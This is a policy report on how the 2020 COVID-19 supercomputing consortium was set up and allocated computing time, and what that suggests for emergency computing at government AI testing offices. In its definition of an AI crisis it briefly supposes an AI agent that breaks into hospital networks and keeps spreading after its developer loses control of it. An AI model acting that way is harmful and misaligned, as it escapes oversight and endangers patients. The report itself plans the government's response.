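# The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium as a precedent for emergency computing in an AI crisis

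## What was the COVID-19 computing consortium, and why compare it with an AI emergency?

The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium (the Consortium) was a partnership of government agencies, companies, laboratories and universities that gave researchers free use of powerful computers for work on the pandemic. President Trump announced it on 22 March 2020, after about a week of preparation. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the US Department of Energy and IBM led it, according to the Department of Energy's *President Trump Announces New Effort to Unleash U.S. Supercomputing Resources* (2020). The Consortium supported more than 110 projects and stopped accepting new requests on 1 May 2022.

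The consortium is relevant to AI policy because governments could face a similar problem. Several now have offices that test advanced AI models for dangers, and at least the American one is very small. In an emergency, such an office could need much more computing power than it has, at short notice, when most of the suitable machines belong to others. In 2020, the owners of such machines made them available within days, free of charge. That August, the trade magazine DCD described the consortium as the largest public-private computing partnership ever created.

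### Supercomputers, clouds and the wait for time on them

A supercomputer is a large set of computers, or nodes, joined by a network fast enough for all of them to work on a single calculation. Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was the fastest in the world when the pandemic began. It had 4,608 nodes, each with two ordinary processors (CPUs) and six GPUs, which are chips that do many calculations at once. GPUs are well suited to simulating molecules and air flows. They are also well suited to training and running AI models, and nearly all advanced AI now depends on them. Each CPU contains multiple cores that can work on separate tasks, so descriptions of large machines usually also give the number of cores.

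Engineers measure supercomputer speed in petaflops, each equal to a million billion arithmetic operations per second. A machine's rating depends on how precisely it stores each number. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku had a theoretical top speed of 537 petaflops with 64-bit numbers, the usual standard for scientific work, and 2,150 petaflops with the 16-bit numbers common in AI training. Sellers of AI chips tend to quote speeds at the lower precision, so a petaflop figure from the Consortium may not be directly comparable with one from a present-day AI data centre.

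Cloud computing means renting computers in a company's data centre over the internet. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are the largest sellers. A customer pays by the hour or second and can start within minutes if the company has machines free.

Public research supercomputers are generally free for academic users, so committees of scientists, rather than price, determine who gets to use them. A research group applies for an allocation, a set amount of time on a machine, and reviewers weigh the scientific case and the technical plan. *The Covid-19 High-Performance Computing Consortium* (Brase, Campbell and colleagues, 2022), an account by people who founded and ran the partnership, reports that XSEDE, the National Science Foundation programme that managed allocations on American academic supercomputers, handled nearly 2,000 requests a year. Paul Dabbar, then the under secretary for science at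 the Department of Energy, told DCD that submission, peer review and selection typically take about three months. That delay does little harm to a project that will run for years, but in March 2020 it would have kept researchers waiting through the whole first wave of the pandemic.

### Who joined and what they gave

The Consortium had eleven founding organisations. Four were federal (the White House science office, the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and NASA), five were companies (IBM, Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and Hewlett Packard Enterprise) and two were universities (the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute). The Department of Energy brought in five of its national laboratories, so the total is fifteen if the laboratories are counted instead of the department. Brase and colleagues put the later membership at 43.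 Their list, dated 6 November 2021, includes ten companies, seven Department of Energy laboratories, and computing centres in Japan, South Korea, Switzerland, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

Members contributed very different resources. The national laboratories offered whole supercomputers, from Summit at 200 petaflops down to a Livermore machine of about a tenth of a petaflop. NASA offered five systems with a combined speed of 19 petaflops. The National Science Foundation contributed the academic centres it funds and, through XSEDE, the staff and software for handling applications. Universities contributed their own machines, which were mostly smaller.

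Microsoft, Google, Amazon and IBM gave time on their clouds, and IBM also provided a 2.8-petaflop research cluster. The final website of the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium lists no machine from Intel, which lent engineers and gave away licences for programming tools. Nvidia, the leading maker of GPUs, provided time on its own supercomputer and a team of specialists to speed up researchers' programs. Nine other organisations, which the Consortium called affiliates, provided software and advice. One of them, MathWorks, made its MATLAB software free on the machines allocated to researchers.

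The specialists mattered because a scientist with access to Summit may still be unable to use it well. Jeremy Smith, who directed molecular biophysics at Oak Ridge, told DCD that it is hard to get thousands of CPUs and GPUs "all talking to each other so they're not idle for very long". The laboratory had a group of people who did this.

The foreign centres joined after the launch. Japan's RIKEN institute made about 89 petaflops of Fugaku available a year before the machine was due to enter regular service. The Korea Institute of Science and Technology Information offered its 25.7-petaflop Nurion machine. China, which had some of the world's largest supercomputers, was not part of the consortium. Dabbar attributed this to security concerns and the Chinese government's lack of openness about research.

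### What the totals measured

Published figures for the Consortium's size vary, mostly because it grew. At the launch, the trade news site insideHPC (2020) reported 16 systems with more than 330 petaflops. Three days later, the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *DOE provides more detail on COVID-19 supercomputing consortium* (2020) gave the same numbers. Brase and colleagues round the capacity down to "over 300" petaflops. In August, DCD gave the starting size as 30 supercomputers and over 400 petaflops, which probably includes members that joined in the first weeks.

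| Date of the figure | Members | Petaflops | GPUs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | 11 founding organisations | over 330 | 34,000 | insideHPC for capacity; Brase and colleagues for members |
| August 2020 | no count | 600 | no count | DCD |
| November 2021 (member list) | 43 | over 600 | over 50,000 | Brase and colleagues |
| Final website, undated counters | 42 | 603 | 49,800 | COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium |

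The difference between 42 and 43 members is unimportant, though a little odd. The final website gives the lower total, even though it names three universities missing from the November 2021 list. The website's counters may be older than its member list.

A more serious problem is that the petaflops are the speeds of machines that researchers could apply to use. The Consortium's catalogue lists Summit at its full 200 petaflops and all 4,608 nodes, although Oak Ridge never gave the whole machine over to COVID-19 work. Fugaku is an exception, because RIKEN stated the portion it was making available. For the cloud companies, the catalogue lists the types of machine on offer but no total speed. The headline figure therefore overstates how much computing the supercomputer centres gave up and leaves the cloud companies' share uncertain.

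Bronson Messer, the director of science at Oak Ridge's computing facility, told DCD that COVID-19 projects had received "hundreds of thousands of node hours" on Summit since the beginning of February 2020. A node-hour is one node working for one hour, and the whole of Summit produces about 110,000 of them in a day. The projects therefore received the equivalent of roughly two to nine days of the full machine, spread over a period of months. That was a lot of computing for the research groups, but a small part of Summit's capacity in that time.

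No comparable estimate is possible for the Consortium as a whole, because the organisers had no time to connect the members' machines to XSEDE's system for tracking computer use. Brase and colleagues list the resulting lack of usage data among the lessons for next time.

Most of the consortium's measured capacity in March 2020 was already publicly owned. Summit, which belonged to the federal government, alone supplied about three-fifths of the petaflops at the launch. It had six GPUs in every node, which gave it some 27,600 of the consortium's 34,000 GPUs. Companies were still prominent in the partnership, and their clouds were useful to many projects.

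### The government offices that test AI

The American office is now on its third name. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that houses the office, gives its current official name in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The change was recent when FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) appeared on 28 October. The new name fits an executive order of 29 September 2026 that made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, as Compton reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Most of the office's published work carries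 the abbreviation CAISI, so that is used here for the office under either name.

CAISI makes voluntary agreements with AI developers, leads unclassified tests of what their models can do, especially in hacking, biology and chemical weapons, and assesses foreign models. It recently worked with the company Scale AI to produce 600 chemistry questions for measuring how much a model would help a novice with work that has both harmless and harmful uses. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and had no permanent leader in early November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

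The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. It tests advanced models, sometimes before release, and has run several evaluations jointly with the American office.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots and AI agents. Unlike CAISI and UK AISI, it is a regulator. The Commission can require documents from a developer, demand access to a model and impose fines.

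### The comparison

In this report, an AI crisis is a sudden, serious harm or threat that has an AI system as its cause or main weapon and requires a government to respond within days or weeks. One example would be an AI agent that broke into hospital networks and kept spreading, whether someone sent it or its developer lost control of it. Another would be the discovery that a model already on thousands of private computers can reliably help someone make a nerve agent. A slow loss of jobs to automation would not qualify, even if severe, because it would not require a response within weeks.

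American planners use the broader term "AI incident", which also covers ordinary failures. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) quotes the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which calls for adding AI to the government's existing incident response procedures to limit the damage to critical services if AI systems fail.

The Consortium provided scientists with surge compute, which is computing power that an organization does not normally have but can use for a limited time in an emergency. Its founders thought the method would work for other emergencies, and Brase and colleagues mention hurricanes, earthquakes and wildfires. They do not mention AI, so applying the method to an AI crisis needs a separate argument.

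This report considers an AI emergency in which a small public body suddenly needs computing power and has to use machines that belong to someone else. The events of 2020 match the sudden need very well, but they match the ownership of the machines only partly, because much of the capacity belonged to the federal government. The small public body has no real equivalent in the Consortium, whose users were research groups, mostly at universities, and whose donors included the government. In an AI crisis, the government office would be the user, and it might run tests whose results it could not publish. The Consortium supported only open, publishable work and had no formal agreements between its members.

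In March 2020, IBM took its proposal to Michael Kratsios, then a White House technology official. He now directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that Lutnick has invited him to help manage CAISI. An American request for surge compute might well go through him again. It would also go to some of the same companies, but Google and Microsoft now build advanced AI models themselves, and in an AI crisis the model under investigation could be one of theirs.

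## How was it set up in a week?

IBM took its idea to the White House on Tuesday 17 March 2020, and President Trump announced the Consortium on Sunday 22 March. IBM had begun sounding people out on 11 March, so the project went from first idea to launch in eleven days, which is still very short for a partnership of federal agencies, universities and competing companies. The founders managed it largely by joining up things that already existed.

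### Separate efforts in early March

Several owners of large computers were already offering time to COVID-19 researchers before anyone proposed pooling the machines. On 5 March the National Science Foundation (NSF) invited scientists to apply for its rapid grants for urgent work and to request time on supercomputers it funds. NSF's *Dear Colleague Letter* (2020) named five machines, including Frontera in Texas, the most powerful on any American campus. Applicants had to contact NSF's computing office first so it could make sure time was available.

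Brase and colleagues list other offers from the same period. Rensselaer opened its AiMOS supercomputer to COVID-19 work. Google offered $20 million in cloud credits, partly through Harvard's Global Health Institute, and Amazon started a programme for diagnostic tests. The Department of Energy was organising a "virtual laboratory" to open up its research facilities, including its computers. Nobody coordinated these efforts, so a biologist who needed computing time had to find out who was offering it and then follow that owner's procedure.

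Dario Gil, IBM's director of research, wanted to bring the owners together and give researchers one place to apply. After the first discussions on 11 and 12 March, his colleague Michael Rosenfield spent the weekend putting the idea to the Department of Energy's Oak Ridge, Livermore and Argonne national laboratories. Their support mattered a great deal because the department then ran four of the world's ten most powerful supercomputers. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Rensselaer were also keen. By Monday 16 March the group had a plan for a free public-private pool of computing power.

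### From the phone call to the first project

On Tuesday 17 March Gil called Michael Kratsios at the White House. Kratsios gave the job to Jake Taylor, who handled quantum computing at the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and passed the plan to Paul Dabbar at the Department of Energy. Gil recalled in Scientific American's *Inside the Global Race to Fight COVID-19 Using the World's Fastest Supercomputers* that within 24 hours the participants had outlined what membership would involve. IBM began work on a website the next day.

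Taylor's own account appeared that October in the Belfer Center's *Research Communities*. He recalled that the group aimed to launch by the following Monday and spent Thursday negotiating with the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and NASA over the use of their computers, while also approaching companies. That same day, it set up two committees, one to judge proposals and the other to match them with computers.

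The other important step on 19 March was to bring in XSEDE. Manish Parashar, who ran the National Science Foundation's computing office and had co-signed the letter of 5 March, had recommended XSEDE. He and Taylor contacted its head, John Towns, and by Sunday 22 March Towns's team had a complete system for receiving and reviewing proposals. The White House had meanwhile decided that the president would introduce the Consortium at a news conference that day, and Brase and colleagues write that the system was "luckily" ready.

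The main website opened on 23 March. The first proposal arrived on 24 March and the first project started on 26 March. Researchers had submitted 50 proposals by 15 April and 100 by 9 May.

### Four kinds of speed

The week covers only the time it took to announce the consortium. Other stages took longer, and some of them would matter more to an emergency planner.

| Stage | Date in 2020 | Time since the call to the White House |
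|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 22 March | 5 days |
| First user: first project started | 26 March | 9 days |
| Wide use: 50 projects active | 15 May | 59 days |
| First useful result: ventilator study sent to the regulator | by July | three to four months |

The first users were quick partly because they were experienced. Thomas Cheatham's team at the University of Utah applied on the last Sunday in March and had approval by Tuesday. According to Nextgov's *Inside the U.S.-Led COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium*, the team had long used large allocations on publicly funded machines and was adapting a method from the Ebola outbreak of around 2015. Cheatham said the Consortium helped more through "the ready and immediate access to the resources" than through the amount of computing.

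The Consortium had 50 active projects less than eight weeks after its launch, according to a later Department of Energy presentation. By 1 July, Nextgov reported, it had received more than 148 proposals, approved 78 and got 68 running. These are counts of projects, which could be large or small.

The date of the first useful result depends on what counts as useful. The table uses a study by Amanda Randles's team at Duke University, which simulated air flow through a device for sharing one ventilator between patients. *The world's supercomputers joined forces against COVID-19* (Gil, 2020) reported in July that the team had used more than 500,000 compute hours, completed work in six weeks that might have taken months, and just sent its results to the US Food and Drug Administration. The regulator could act on these results, but the device was not yet in hospitals.

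A looser definition would give an earlier date, based on work done without the Consortium. In mid-February, researchers at Oak Ridge and the University of Tennessee had already posted the results of a search of more than 8,000 compounds, run on Summit, which identified 77 for further study. They already had access to the machine, so they did not need a new partnership. The Consortium extended that kind of access to people outside the laboratories.

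Gil told Nextgov that setting up the partnership, with its quick reviews, matching and onboarding, should count as "our first major success". That is a fair judgement of the organisers' work, but in an AI crisis a fast launch would not be enough. A government office would need to reach the last row of the table in about the time the Consortium took to reach the second. This comparison is a little harsh on the Consortium, because drug and device research is slow by nature.

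### Why it went so fast

The clearest reason was that XSEDE's software and staff were already handling supercomputer applications, so Towns's team could concentrate on what was new. The team wrote guidance for applicants on how reviewers would judge proposals, how to lay them out and which machines were available. Taylor says the leaders limited proposals to three pages and asked for work that could have an effect within six months. Brase and colleagues call the use of existing processes "critical", and the Department of Energy also drew the lesson "Don't reinvent process" for future emergencies.

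Taylor gives most of the credit to trust. He had earlier helped to build a consortium of quantum technology organisations, which took three years to set up and had about 160 members at its launch. In March 2020 he followed the same steps much faster. He thinks this was possible because his office had already worked with the main owners of supercomputers on the National Strategic Computing Initiative, a federal programme that President Obama had started in 2015 and the Trump administration had kept. It also helped that Gil sat on the president's council of science advisers and that IBM had built supercomputers for the national laboratories. Dabbar said in Science Node's *A problem for humankind* that IBM and his department were "very well-aligned day-to-day".

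Taylor wrote this while arguing for standing partnerships, so he had a reason to stress relationships. The experience of later members partly supports him. Dell began joining in April and needed about a month. American diplomats opened talks with Japan in mid-April, and Fugaku joined in late June. By then, however, the Consortium had a formal procedure for new members, in which the White House science office checked them and the executive board made a decision. Dell and the Japanese may have been slower because of this procedure, because they were outside the original group, or both.

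Relying on people who knew each other also meant that the founders, who came from computing, brought in few people from medicine or emergency management. Brase and colleagues believe that early work with the National Institutes of Health, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Federal Emergency Management Agency could have made the Consortium much more useful in patient care and epidemiology. They recommend negotiating agreements with these agencies in advance.

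Support from senior officials removed another possible delay, since federal agencies had to agree to lend supercomputers they used for their own work. Dabbar assigned both of his department's supercomputing offices to the task, including the one in the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons. The White House announcement included statements from the energy secretary and the heads of NASA, the National Science Foundation and the nuclear agency, which offered ten supercomputers. After these public statements, agency staff could hardly treat requests for COVID-19 computing time as a low priority.

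### The statement of intent and its price

The founders also avoided a long legal negotiation. Instead of signing contracts with one another, they agreed to a simple statement of intent, which Brase and colleagues summarise. Members would provide their computers and expertise to COVID-19 researchers for free. They would take part at their own risk, without liability to each other. If one company's cloud failed in the middle of a project, for example, the other members could not expect compensation from it. Members would also take part without intending to influence or restrict one another, which was probably a useful assurance in a group that included rival cloud companies and some of their government customers.

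Gil later said that the partnership had been "achieved without exchange of money or contracts" (Route Fifty, 2021). This was true between the members, but individual projects still needed agreements. The Department of Energy's *Q&A with Under Secretary Paul Dabbar* (2020) explained that the member hosting a project would settle the terms of access with the research team. The organisers expected this to be slow, since it was the only stage that required signatures. But the founders had left the legal work to hosts that already had standard forms for it, and the hosts' staff gave it priority and usually finished in a day or two.

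The arrangement gave the Consortium no power over its members. Taylor writes that its role was to highlight options for them, "rather than directing specific usage". A member could offer less computing time than people hoped, or stop offering it, without breaking a contract. This suited March 2020, when, as Taylor found, everyone wanted to help. It would work less well in an emergency where a member had something to lose by helping.

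The more immediate drawback was that the consortium supported only open, publishable work, a restriction Brase and colleagues attribute to the lack of formal agreements and the mixture of public and private machines. A drug company with an unpatented compound would normally want to know who could see its proposal, who would own the results and what the host could do with its data. The statement of intent did not settle these questions. Companies could still take part if they were willing to work in the open. PostEra, a British start-up collecting drug designs from scientists around the world, took part on those terms.

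Brase and colleagues think the restriction probably made the Consortium less effective, especially in supporting companies' work on treatments and patient care. Most of the research the Consortium sped up was in universities, with a smaller amount in small companies. Brase and colleagues suggest a "lightweight framework" for confidential work in future crises. The Department of Energy likewise concluded that substantial private involvement requires intellectual property policies prepared in advance. An AI testing office would need something similar, because an unreleased model is a trade secret and the details of a dangerous capability may have to stay secret too.

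### Europe's fast-track call

Europe is a useful comparison because its supercomputing centres had thought about emergency access before the pandemic. The Partnership for Advanced Computing in Europe (PRACE), a non-profit association with 26 member countries, allocates time on the continent's largest research machines. In March 2020 it introduced a fast track for crises, a "long-planned idea" according to *Lessons learned from urgent computing in Europe* (López, Del Debbio and colleagues, 2021).

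A small scientific committee began work on 21 March, and the first requests arrived a couple of days later. The call for proposals by PRACE (2020), dated 24 March, is only two pages long. PRACE offered time on seven machines in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Switzerland and promised a decision within a week. Applicants emailed a form with about two pages of description. PRACE expected a typical project to last three to six months and use 30 to 50 million core hours (a core hour is one processor core working for one hour). Companies could apply, but all successful applicants had to publish their results quickly and make their data open.

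PRACE's committee normally takes five months to respond to a proposal. López and colleagues report that under the fast track, reviewers finished in a few days and the computing centres handled allocations in about a week on average. The fast-track call drew 80 proposals in four months, compared with 57 and 59 for the two regular calls they cite. HPCwire's *PRACE Boosts Support to COVID-19 Research* (2020) reported that by December PRACE had reviewed 83 proposals from 21 countries and accepted 30.

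Those projects received more than 500 million core hours, which ICIQ's *Viral lessons from Supercomputing* (2021) equates to over 57,000 years of computing. López and colleagues put this at about 40% of a regular call, but they are comparing rates of use. PRACE's fast track gave out half a billion hours over six months, while a regular call gives out 2.5 billion over twelve, so the fast track's total was about a fifth of a regular call's. Unlike the Consortium, PRACE can give a figure for the computing it provided.

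The European lessons are mostly about choosing projects under pressure. The committee avoided supporting several teams doing the same thing, so that the limited computing would cover more approaches. López and colleagues acknowledge that this could favour the first team to apply over the one with the most mature proposal. The committee also had to turn away opportunists who saw an easy route to a supercomputer, and it sent some of them to the regular calls. When useful projects had software that was not ready for the largest machines, it passed some of them to national centres. López and colleagues wanted more proposals that crossed disciplines, such as epidemic models that included the economic effects of a lockdown.

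### What prior planning added

Planning gave Europe no obvious advantage in speed. PRACE took three days to go from a working committee to a published call for proposals, and XSEDE took three days to prepare the Consortium's application system. Both were receiving proposals by about 24 March. The Americans also had to create their partnership and recruit its members that week, whereas PRACE was an established association with its own staff, reviewers and computing centres.

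The European plan had been long in the making but was also incomplete. López and colleagues say that when the pandemic arrived, Europe still had no mechanism for urgent access to large computers on a continental scale. PRACE seems to have had an idea and a suitable organisation, but no emergency scheme ready to use. The comparison therefore cannot show how much a fully prepared scheme would have helped.

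PRACE did have clear rules from the start. In its call for proposals, it stated that companies were eligible and specified what all applicants would have to publish. It also provided storage for the resulting data. But it had no better solution than the Consortium for confidential work.

The American organisers mostly regretted lacking things that are hard to arrange in a week. Brase and colleagues wished they had already had terms for confidential research, agreements with health agencies and authorisation to use government-owned computers. López and colleagues add that epidemiology could have given useful answers quickly but was among the fields least ready to use supercomputers, and they argue that such preparation has to happen in normal times. In 2020, the organisers could improvise a website, a review panel and a list of willing donors, but planning would have helped most with getting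 legal permissions and preparing users.

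## How was computing time shared out, and who gave it up?

As is usual in academic supercomputing, the Consortium had scientists judge each proposal before anyone assigned it a machine, but it cut the process from about three months to a few days, mainly by having reviewers and computer owners meet every day. Clearing space on busy machines was a smaller problem, although other scientists lost some computing time as a result.

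### From proposal to first run

In April 2020, a team of chemists who wanted to simulate how existing drugs would bind to one of the virus's proteins could submit a three-page proposal through XSEDE's website. Reviewers would judge it on five criteria, according to Brase and colleagues: the potential benefit to the COVID-19 response, the feasibility of the method, the need for a supercomputer, the team's experience with such machines, and the amount of computing required.

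The scientific review panel met every day at 11 a.m., according to the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's page *University of Virginia Simulating COVID-19 Interventions on Bridges*. Its members were specialists from many research organisations. On Tuesday they would discuss the chemists' proposal and, if they thought it good enough, recommend it to a second panel. This panel, made up of people from the organisations providing the computers, matched projects to machines. The chemists could ask for a particular machine, perhaps one that already ran their software, and the panel would either agree or find another that suited the work. It normally decided the same afternoon, and the team could have its computer as early as Wednesday morning. NERSC, the Department of Energy's computing centre at Berkeley, allowed one to two days for review and matching.

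Before running anything, the chemists had to complete onboarding at the host site, which usually took another day or two. *COVID-19 Efforts at OLCF* (Tourassi, 2020) describes the procedure for Summit. Oak Ridge accepted the Consortium's scientific review instead of doing its own. It then signed a user agreement with the team's institution, checked the project against export control rules and asked the lead scientist to take responsibility for monitoring the work. A typical award was 50,000 to 100,000 node-hours, or between half a day and a day of the whole machine. The lead scientist had to send a weekly progress report.

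Confidential data could slow onboarding. Oak Ridge wanted to let researchers analyse patient records on Summit, and its engineers had designed a system that kept the records encrypted until they were used. A month after the Consortium's launch, the laboratory's security officer was still reviewing the system. An AI testing office that brought a secret model to someone else's computer would probably need similar approval.

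Two bodies governed the process. The Executive Board, chaired by IBM's Dario Gil, had the final say on all matters and met weekly at first, then monthly. Under it, the Science and Computing Executive Committee ran daily operations and supervised the two panels. John Towns of XSEDE and Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore led both panels, which must have made it easier to pass proposals between them.

Putting the providers on the matching panel helped because they knew their machines and could commit them immediately. It also let them see the proposals that the reviewers recommended, which did little harm when all the research was open. But in an AI crisis, a testing office might not want a cloud company to read its plan for investigating that company's own model.

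### How selective the reviewers were

By early 2022 the panels had reviewed more than 200 proposals, and the Consortium had supported over 115 projects (114 by the Department of Energy's count). The acceptance rate was therefore about 57%, though both totals are approximate.

This was a high acceptance rate by the standards of large supercomputers. In the first main competition for Frontera, the machine in Texas, about one-third of proposals succeeded, according to HPCwire's *NSF Awards Compute Time on TACC's Frontera Supercomputer to 49 Projects*. Applicants had to show they could use at least 250,000 node-hours a year, which probably deterred many weaker teams. Europe's fast-track call, also limited to COVID-19, accepted 30 of 83 proposals, or 36%.

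The difference suggests that the Consortium was not especially short of computers. Reviewers for an oversubscribed machine have to reject good proposals for lack of computing time. The Consortium's reviewers seem to have asked mainly whether a proposal was worth doing and whether the team could do it, and they still rejected about two in five. Since experience with supercomputers was one of the criteria, doctors with a useful question but no computing specialist were at a disadvantage.

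The panels could decide within a day partly because they received few proposals. The first 100 arrived in under seven weeks, or about two a day, while XSEDE normally handled five or six requests a day. A scheme with thousands of applicants might not be able to decide as quickly. By 1 July 2020, the Consortium had received about three-quarters of all the proposals it would review over two years. In other emergencies, most users of surge compute may well apply near the beginning too.

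Some owners who offered machines found few users. HLRS, the supercomputing centre in Stuttgart, opened its new 26-petaflop machine, Hawk, to urgent COVID-19 work in March 2020. Its *High-Performance Computing in the Year of COVID-19* counts eight such projects that year. The centre was better known for engineering than for biology, which may explain the low number.

### The missing record of use

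No shared system recorded how long researchers ran on each machine, so nobody knows how much of the Consortium's 600 petaflops they used. Brase and colleagues write that a common system for accounts would also have made matching and onboarding much easier.

Several sites published their own figures. Oak Ridge's annual report to the Department of Energy, *High Performance Computing Facility Operational Assessment 2020* (Abraham, Abston and colleagues, 2021), gives the figure for Summit. The Frontera figure comes from *Frontera User's Meeting Welcome and Intro* (2021) by Stanzione, who ran the machine and sat on the Consortium's board. The others come from Berkeley Lab's *NERSC Supports COVID-19 Pandemic Response* (2020), an undated PSC page, and HPCwire (2020).

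| Machine | COVID-19 computing | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit, Oak Ridge | over 2 million node-hours in 2020 | 23 projects, including some from outside the Consortium | Abraham and colleagues |
| Frontera, Texas | about 30% of the machine's time, March to August 2020 | all emergency COVID-19 work | Stanzione |
| Cori, Berkeley | 2.5 million node-hours, April to November 2020 | time allotted, which may exceed time used | Berkeley Lab |
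| Pittsburgh's machines | 18 million CPU-hours | 12 projects, from the Consortium and other programmes | PSC |
| Google Cloud | about 75 million CPU-hours | one drug search at Harvard, possibly outside the Consortium | HPCwire |

These figures are all partial and should not be added together. A node of Summit has a top speed of about 43 teraflops (thousandths of a petaflop), mostly from its GPUs, while a node of Frontera's main system has about 5. An hour on a Summit node therefore provides much more computing than an hour on a Frontera node, at least for software that can use GPUs. Time allotted is also a poor guide to time used. By 23 April 2020, Oak Ridge had promised eight projects 1.25 million node-hours on Summit, but they had used only 287,000.

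Another difficulty is that researchers could get time on the same machine in several ways. Pittsburgh accepted COVID-19 projects from the Consortium, from XSEDE's ordinary process and at its own discretion. Oak Ridge also had several routes. VentureBeat's *COVID-19 HPC Consortium's supercomputing effort is helping scientists better understand COVID-19* gives a narrower count for Summit. Nvidia, which made the machine's GPUs, estimated that 14 Consortium projects had used over 3 million GPU-hours there. At six GPUs per node, that is about 500,000 node-hours, but the estimate covers only part of the year.

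Oak Ridge reported that Summit had 40.6 million node-hours available in 2020. COVID-19 research received about 5% of them, equal to about 18 days of the entire machine. The average COVID-19 project used about 87,000 node-hours, or roughly half a million GPU-hours if it kept every GPU busy.

Frontera's operators gave up a much larger share: 30 per cent of the machine's time for six months, equivalent to about 55 days of the full machine. Calculating a national total would require similar figures from every member, and the cloud companies would have to report how much of their free computing time researchers used.

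### How operators free a busy machine

Supercomputers normally have little spare capacity. Users put their jobs in a queue, and scheduling software starts each job when enough nodes are available. *Interactive and Urgent HPC* (Reuther, Arndt and colleagues, 2026), a review of how computing centres handle work that cannot wait, reports that centres commonly keep machines over 95% busy because managers use this figure to justify the cost to funders. Waits range from minutes to weeks.

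Operators can avoid such waits for urgent work by keeping some nodes empty. People who run these centres have told Reuther and colleagues that less than 10% of a machine is enough for most users who need an immediate response, though they disagree about what to do when more is needed. *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), a federal plan from the National Science and Technology Council for a permanent successor to the Consortium, calls for 20% extra capacity, which researchers could use for ordinary work between emergencies.

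If operators know in advance when an urgent job will come, they can reserve nodes for it. The supercomputing centre in Pittsburgh reserved more than 720 servers every night so that epidemiologists at the University of Virginia could simulate the spread of the virus in American states. It also dedicated 40% of its Bridges machine to simulations of national importance. Reservations are less useful on the first day of an unexpected crisis, because operators will not have made any yet.

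A discretionary share lets a laboratory's director award computing time without waiting for the next annual competition. On Summit this share is about 10%, with around 60% going to the largest competition and 30% to another programme. In April 2020 Oak Ridge handled all its COVID-19 proposals through the director's share. A tenth of Summit's time in 2020 was about 4 million node-hours, twice what the COVID-19 projects received, although the share also had to support other work. The director can use the share to approve a project, but the project's jobs still need free nodes to run.

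Operators can collect those nodes as running jobs finish, by moving the urgent work to the front of the queue and stopping the scheduler from giving newly free nodes to anyone else. If this is too slow, they can interrupt running jobs. Programs that regularly save their state to disk can later continue from the last save and lose only the work done since then, while others have to start again. Some centres offer users cheaper time or higher priority for jobs that operators may interrupt. The computing centre in Göttingen, Germany, has begun to offer such jobs, but few users have chosen them, and it is looking for better incentives.

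### How long the wait would be

A simple calculation shows how much operators can do without interrupting anyone. It assumes a machine of 4,600 nodes, about the size of Summit, with 95% of them busy and the time left on running jobs spread evenly between zero and 12 hours. The operators need 20% of the machine, or 920 nodes.

At the start, 230 nodes are idle, so the operators need 690 more. The other 4,370 nodes come free over 12 hours, at a rate of about 364 an hour. Dividing 690 by 364 gives 1.9 hours. In general, if *T* is the longest time left on any job, *i* the idle share at the start and *f* the share needed, the wait is

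*t* = *T* × (*f* − *i*) / (1 − *i*).

Under the same assumptions, half of the machine would be free in 5.7 hours. If the longest job had 48 hours left instead of 12, freeing a fifth of the machine would take 7.6 hours.

The estimate of two hours is rough, because real jobs do not end so evenly. On Summit in 2020, jobs that each occupied at least a fifth of the machine accounted for 43% of the computing time. When one of these ends, it frees all the nodes the operators need at once, but they might have to wait several hours for it. Many jobs run for less than the maximum time, though, which would shorten the wait. Under these assumptions, the wait could never exceed 12 hours.

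The waste would also be small. If the urgent job needed all 920 nodes at once, the newly freed ones would sit idle for an average of just under an hour. That would waste about 650 node-hours in total, less than 1% of Summit's daily capacity.

By comparison, the Consortium's review and matching took one or two days, and onboarding usually took another one or two. This was very fast, but still many times longer than the two hours in the example. The slow steps were those where people made decisions and signed agreements.

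### Other sources of delay

Reuther and colleagues broadly support this conclusion. They consider good scheduling necessary but not enough, and many of the obstacles they describe come from policy. A centre that has promised its funders 95% use will be reluctant to leave nodes empty. Some centres have lowered the target or excluded some kinds of idle time from the calculation.

They also describe technical delays that the calculation leaves out. An urgent job may have to wait for its data to arrive from another site, which can take as long as waiting for nodes. Many users share the same storage system, and heavy use by a few of them can make it up to 100 times slower than expected. Sending data straight to the computing nodes avoids the storage system but may require an exception to the site's firewall rules, which involves the security staff again.

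User accounts are also a problem. Many people in a large scientific team may need the results without having an account on the supercomputer. If they share one account, the centre cannot easily tell who did what, but if everyone applies separately, its staff have many more accounts to manage.

A power failure in 2025 showed how quickly a prepared team can move its work to another computing centre. Scientists at an X-ray laser in California were analysing their measurements on computers at NERSC when the failure shut down most of that centre's systems. Their software was in containers, packages that include everything a program needs to run on a different machine. The team copied its data and database to Oak Ridge in about half an hour and resumed the analysis there about an hour after the failure. The team had evidently arranged access to Oak Ridge beforehand.

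A government AI body could sign agreements, open accounts and test its software at several sites before an emergency. The Consortium could not, because it did not know who its users would be. Moving a large AI model and its test data could still take time, and somebody would have to decide whether the emergency was serious enough to delay other work.

### What other researchers and staff gave up

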